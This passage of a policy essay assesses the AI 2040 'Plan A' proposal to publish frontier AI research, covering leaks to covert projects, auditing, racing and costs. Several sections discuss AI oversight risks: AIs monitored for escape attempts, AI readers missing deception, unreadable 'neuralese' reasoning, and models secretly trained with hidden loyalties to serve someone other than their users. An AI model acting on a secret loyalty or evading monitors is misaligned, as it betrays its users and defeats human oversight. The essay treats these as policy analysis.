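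The speed limit does not protect algorithms and is not meant to. The code for a new training method might be a few megabytes and leave in seconds. The limit also does not apply to the much faster link that carries finished weights from the research sites to the inference data centres, so those data centres need their own protection. The plan also relies on guards searching people for storage devices and on AIs watching other AIs for attempts to escape.

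The limit also restricts how much the public can see. One megabyte a second is about 86 gigabytes a day, shared by the whole world. Sending the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would take a little over four hours, assuming three million tokens each, as before, and about four bytes a token. But if 100,000 agents each wrote a transcript of that length every day, only about 7% of that text could be sent out, or several times that with compression.

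People could ask an AI inside the site to read the rest and send out a short report, but METR and Redwood found that AI readers can miss deception. Bidding for space might also let a company with something to hide buy up the connection and fill it with dull files.

### How much would leak

AI 2040 estimates what share of progress in algorithms would reach outsiders, including covert projects, under each option. The right-hand column below applies these estimates to an invented example in which open research makes training 100 times as efficient. The example assumes that leaks work on a logarithmic scale, so a covert project that learns a share *s* of the progress becomes 100^*s* times as efficient.

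| Option | Share that leaks | Covert project's gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% | 22 times |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% | 9 times |
| Algorithmic security | About 14% | 2 times |

The estimates depend mainly on how much progress is easy to copy. A new model design can spread quickly once somebody describes it. Improvements that come from huge datasets, or that work only with a great many chips, are harder to pass on, so even total transparency wouldn't leak everything. AI 2040 calls the figures very rough, says its writers are not security experts, and invites people who are to make their own forecasts. The figures also don't account for how long a leak would take, though a method that reaches a covert project after five years does much less harm than one that arrives the next day.

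AI 2040's main defence against leaks is to have fewer new methods to leak. It proposes that regulators steer companies towards using more chips rather than better algorithms, and predicts that publication would also discourage research on algorithms. In the example, if publication reduced the improvement from 100 times to about 25 times, a covert project would gain no more under total transparency than under filtered transparency. The choice between the two therefore depends partly on how much publication would slow research.

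The plan also depends on how many chips a covert project could hide. The AI Futures Project assumes the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research, so the open projects together would have 200 times as many as the covert one. But Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Her median estimate of 660,000 is already more than the plan assumes a covert project would have. Most of these smuggled chips presumably do ordinary commercial work, but they are the hardest to trace through sales records.

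DeepSeek shows that good algorithms can help a developer that is short of chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 30.8 million, on better chips. However, DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale, so a covert project with few chips might gain less from them.

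### Bad rules or secret projects

AI 2040 argues for total transparency on the grounds that poor regulation is a greater danger than covert projects. Officials will have to decide, for example, whether a new type of model is safe enough to train. Under today's secrecy, the only technical experts with current information work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Publication would give officials thousands of other people to learn from.

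Someone who thinks covert projects are the greater danger should prefer filtered transparency with heavy redactions or, if very worried, algorithmic security, which would leave the public with little idea whether the research is safe. A ban would leave no new algorithms to steal, though the authors would choose between a ban and Plan A mainly on other grounds. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, one of them says that total transparency is "NOT a load bearing part" of the plan and that the plan could work with less transparency.

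The choice should also depend on how well secrecy works today. Kokotajlo thinks it does little to stop Chinese spies, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports this view. It warns that American AI data centres depend on Chinese-made parts, many of which could be used for spying, and that Chinese intelligence has probably already got in. If so, publishing algorithms would mainly help those without a spy agency, such as a criminal group or a small country with a few thousand chips.

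### Would outsiders improve the safety cases?

The best evidence that publishing research would help auditors comes from an evaluator at METR who helped run its *Frontier Risk Report*. Writing in the blog Planned Obsolescence, the evaluator says total transparency would make auditing AI companies far simpler. METR had to plan its argument before it knew what it would find, because every question to the companies needed an obvious connection to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of how the company trained the model. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the plans.

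For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had sent. Once the redactions were settled and they could talk to more of their peers, those peers raised points METR hadn't considered. This is only one evaluator's experience, but it is credible because an evaluator has more to gain from a world that relies on audits. The evaluator also thinks researchers at rival companies would be the best critics, because they have the expertise and a reason to speak up. These researchers would be less reliable on rules that also applied to their own employers.

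People who find a flaw in a safety case may still disagree about what to do. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes more public knowledge of how companies train AI but finds no procedure in the plan for settling disagreements. It quotes an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while they work. Outsiders notice immediately. American experts want a ban, because a safety case based on tests before release gives little evidence about a model that changes afterwards. Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic doubts that governments would risk the destruction of their chips without first agreeing how to resolve such disputes.

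One of the plan's authors replied that countries would have to "muddle through" case by case, and that this would still be much better than the present situation. That seems right as far as knowledge is concerned, since both governments would at least be arguing about the same facts. But the plan doesn't ensure that the side arguing for the safer course would prevail.

Regulators might also struggle with the volume of work. A commenter on the announcement imagined an American agency of 200 people dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a new method in too little detail for anyone to reproduce it fully, and other companies copy the gist before the agency works out that it may be dangerous. The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow progress in algorithms by more than half, and would rather control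 chips, which are easier to count.

### Would companies stop racing?

AI 2040 argues that a company has little reason to hurry towards a discovery that its rivals will get at once. Its example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its internal activations instead of in readable text. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, but a company that expects a rival to develop neuralese has a reason to do so first. With total transparency, the company could see that no rival was trying. It would also know that developing neuralese would make its own models harder to monitor, in return for an advantage that everyone else would soon share. Under filtered transparency, a company could still keep neuralese secret, and might try to persuade the government that the method was safe.

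Bostrom expected the opposite, that openness about algorithms would tighten the race. Both effects could occur, because publication narrows the gap between companies and also reduces what each can gain from its next discovery. Plan A's limit on capabilities would address part of Bostrom's worry, because a company just behind the leader wouldn't be allowed to rush ahead. Without the limit, his argument would be much harder to answer.

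A company that publishes its research can still profit from being first, which one commenter thought AI 2040 had neglected. Suppose a method earns a company $100 million a month until its rivals catch up. If the rivals take three months to retrain their models, the company makes $300 million, which would justify spending $200 million on the research. Publication would therefore discourage only the less profitable projects.

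Another commenter expected companies to argue about what counts as research and to look for methods that work only with their own data or hardware. Such methods would be fairly welcome under AI 2040, since they are also less useful to a covert project, but they would leave companies with something to race for.

Past experience also seems to count against the proposal. A third commenter pointed out that Google published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their language models. He thought that AI had advanced mainly because researchers gave their ideas away, and that governments should punish people who spread new ones. Much less money depended on AI when Google published the design, so profit may matter more now. Still, the example shows that publication can speed up a field by letting everyone build on each result. AI 2040 relies on regulators to prevent this,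 so publication would reliably slow research only if the rules were already working.

### Could a model have secret loyalties?

A developer could secretly train a model to serve somebody other than its user. An AI that helps officials write laws might quietly favor its developer, or a military AI might obey one politician in an emergency. A government could also order a company to train such a model. AI 2040 argues that total transparency would almost eliminate this danger, because monitors would record and publish every step of training. It considers filtered transparency weaker, since government auditors might be too busy to notice a bias, or might share it.

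The proposal has a gap in how it would detect secret loyalties. Much of the evidence of one would be in the training data, and one of its authors acknowledged, in the discussion below *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, that most of it would be in the opaque database. Only AIs could examine that database. The one team that failed in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment lacked evidence from training data.

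The same discussion included a disagreement about whether an auditor should prefer access to the weights or to the code and data. AI 2040 had argued that code and data are much easier to check than weights, which are just numbers. One commenter said that if he had to choose today, he would take the weights, because more of the existing techniques work with weights alone. Another thought the weights would matter more as reinforcement learning became a larger part of training, since the code and data don't reveal what a model has learned from its rewards.

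Under Plan A, humans could not read the weights or activations. The method that traced the chocolate in the omelette recipe to its cause could still be used, but an AI would have to carry it out and report the result. If that AI came from the same company as the model it was examining, it might have the same loyalty. Using several AIs from competing companies would reduce this risk.

Publication would still make a secret loyalty riskier for anyone to create. The public code would probably show that the company had added a dataset late in training, and the logs would show who had added it. A journalist could ask why, even if she couldn't read the data, whereas today she wouldn't know the dataset existed.

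### What publication would cost

The plan's critics worry most about who else would use the algorithms. One commenter pointed out that people might apply new methods to open-weight models they already have. Plan A would ban more advanced open-weight models, but it couldn't recall the old ones. If a published method made a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 much better at designing weapons, inspectors at the large data centres wouldn't see it.

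Governments also couldn't make published research secret again. A commenter argued that since nobody knows whether openness or secrecy is safer, it would be wise to choose a policy that governments could change later. A possible reply is that governments could stop publishing, but this would protect only new methods.

The commenter who wanted to punish the spread of new ideas proposed instead that Chinese officials work in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones, and that only researchers with security clearance be allowed to learn the methods. One of the authors answered that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Another participant asked what would happen if the researchers discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, since both governments would know it and either could use it secretly.

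AI 2040 admits that if companies couldn't keep their results private, they might avoid research on how their models misbehave and do "safety theater" instead. Charnock and colleagues had the same worry about ordinary disclosure rules. The problem should matter less under total transparency than under a weaker rule, because any outsider who thought of the test a company had avoided could pay for computing time and run it.

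Users might also lose privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan's guarantee that nobody will store customers' conversations covers computers equivalent to only 100,000 H100s, while the plan allows the equivalent of up to 100 billion without it. Governments could therefore read most of what people asked their AIs. The author who replied said that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of the computers had this protection.

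Companies and governments would probably resist this strongly. AI 2040 predicts that the leading companies and much of the American executive branch will dislike it. Companies would lose the methods that keep them ahead, and the United States would lose part of its lead over China. Wan and colleagues found that developers are most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. xAI has objected even to summarizing its training data. A commenter who was mostly convinced by Plan A still thought companies would obstruct total transparency, and suggested releasing some weights to universities and independent researchers instead.

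China might not want the deal either. AI 2040 argues that it would, because it is losing the AI race. According to the critique, an American lead of about eight months may not frighten a country that is ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. If China did catch up, it would have less reason to sign, though the United States would have more.

The proposal has some support. Oza, a commenter, thinks that open algorithms, closed weights and monitored use are about the right balance, and reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak has endorsed the push for more transparency. The METR evaluator would like total transparency, but expects governments to settle for a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. The evaluator describes METR's work as a prototype for that system and wants to push hard for more embedded assessments, but warns that anything less than total transparency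 would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.
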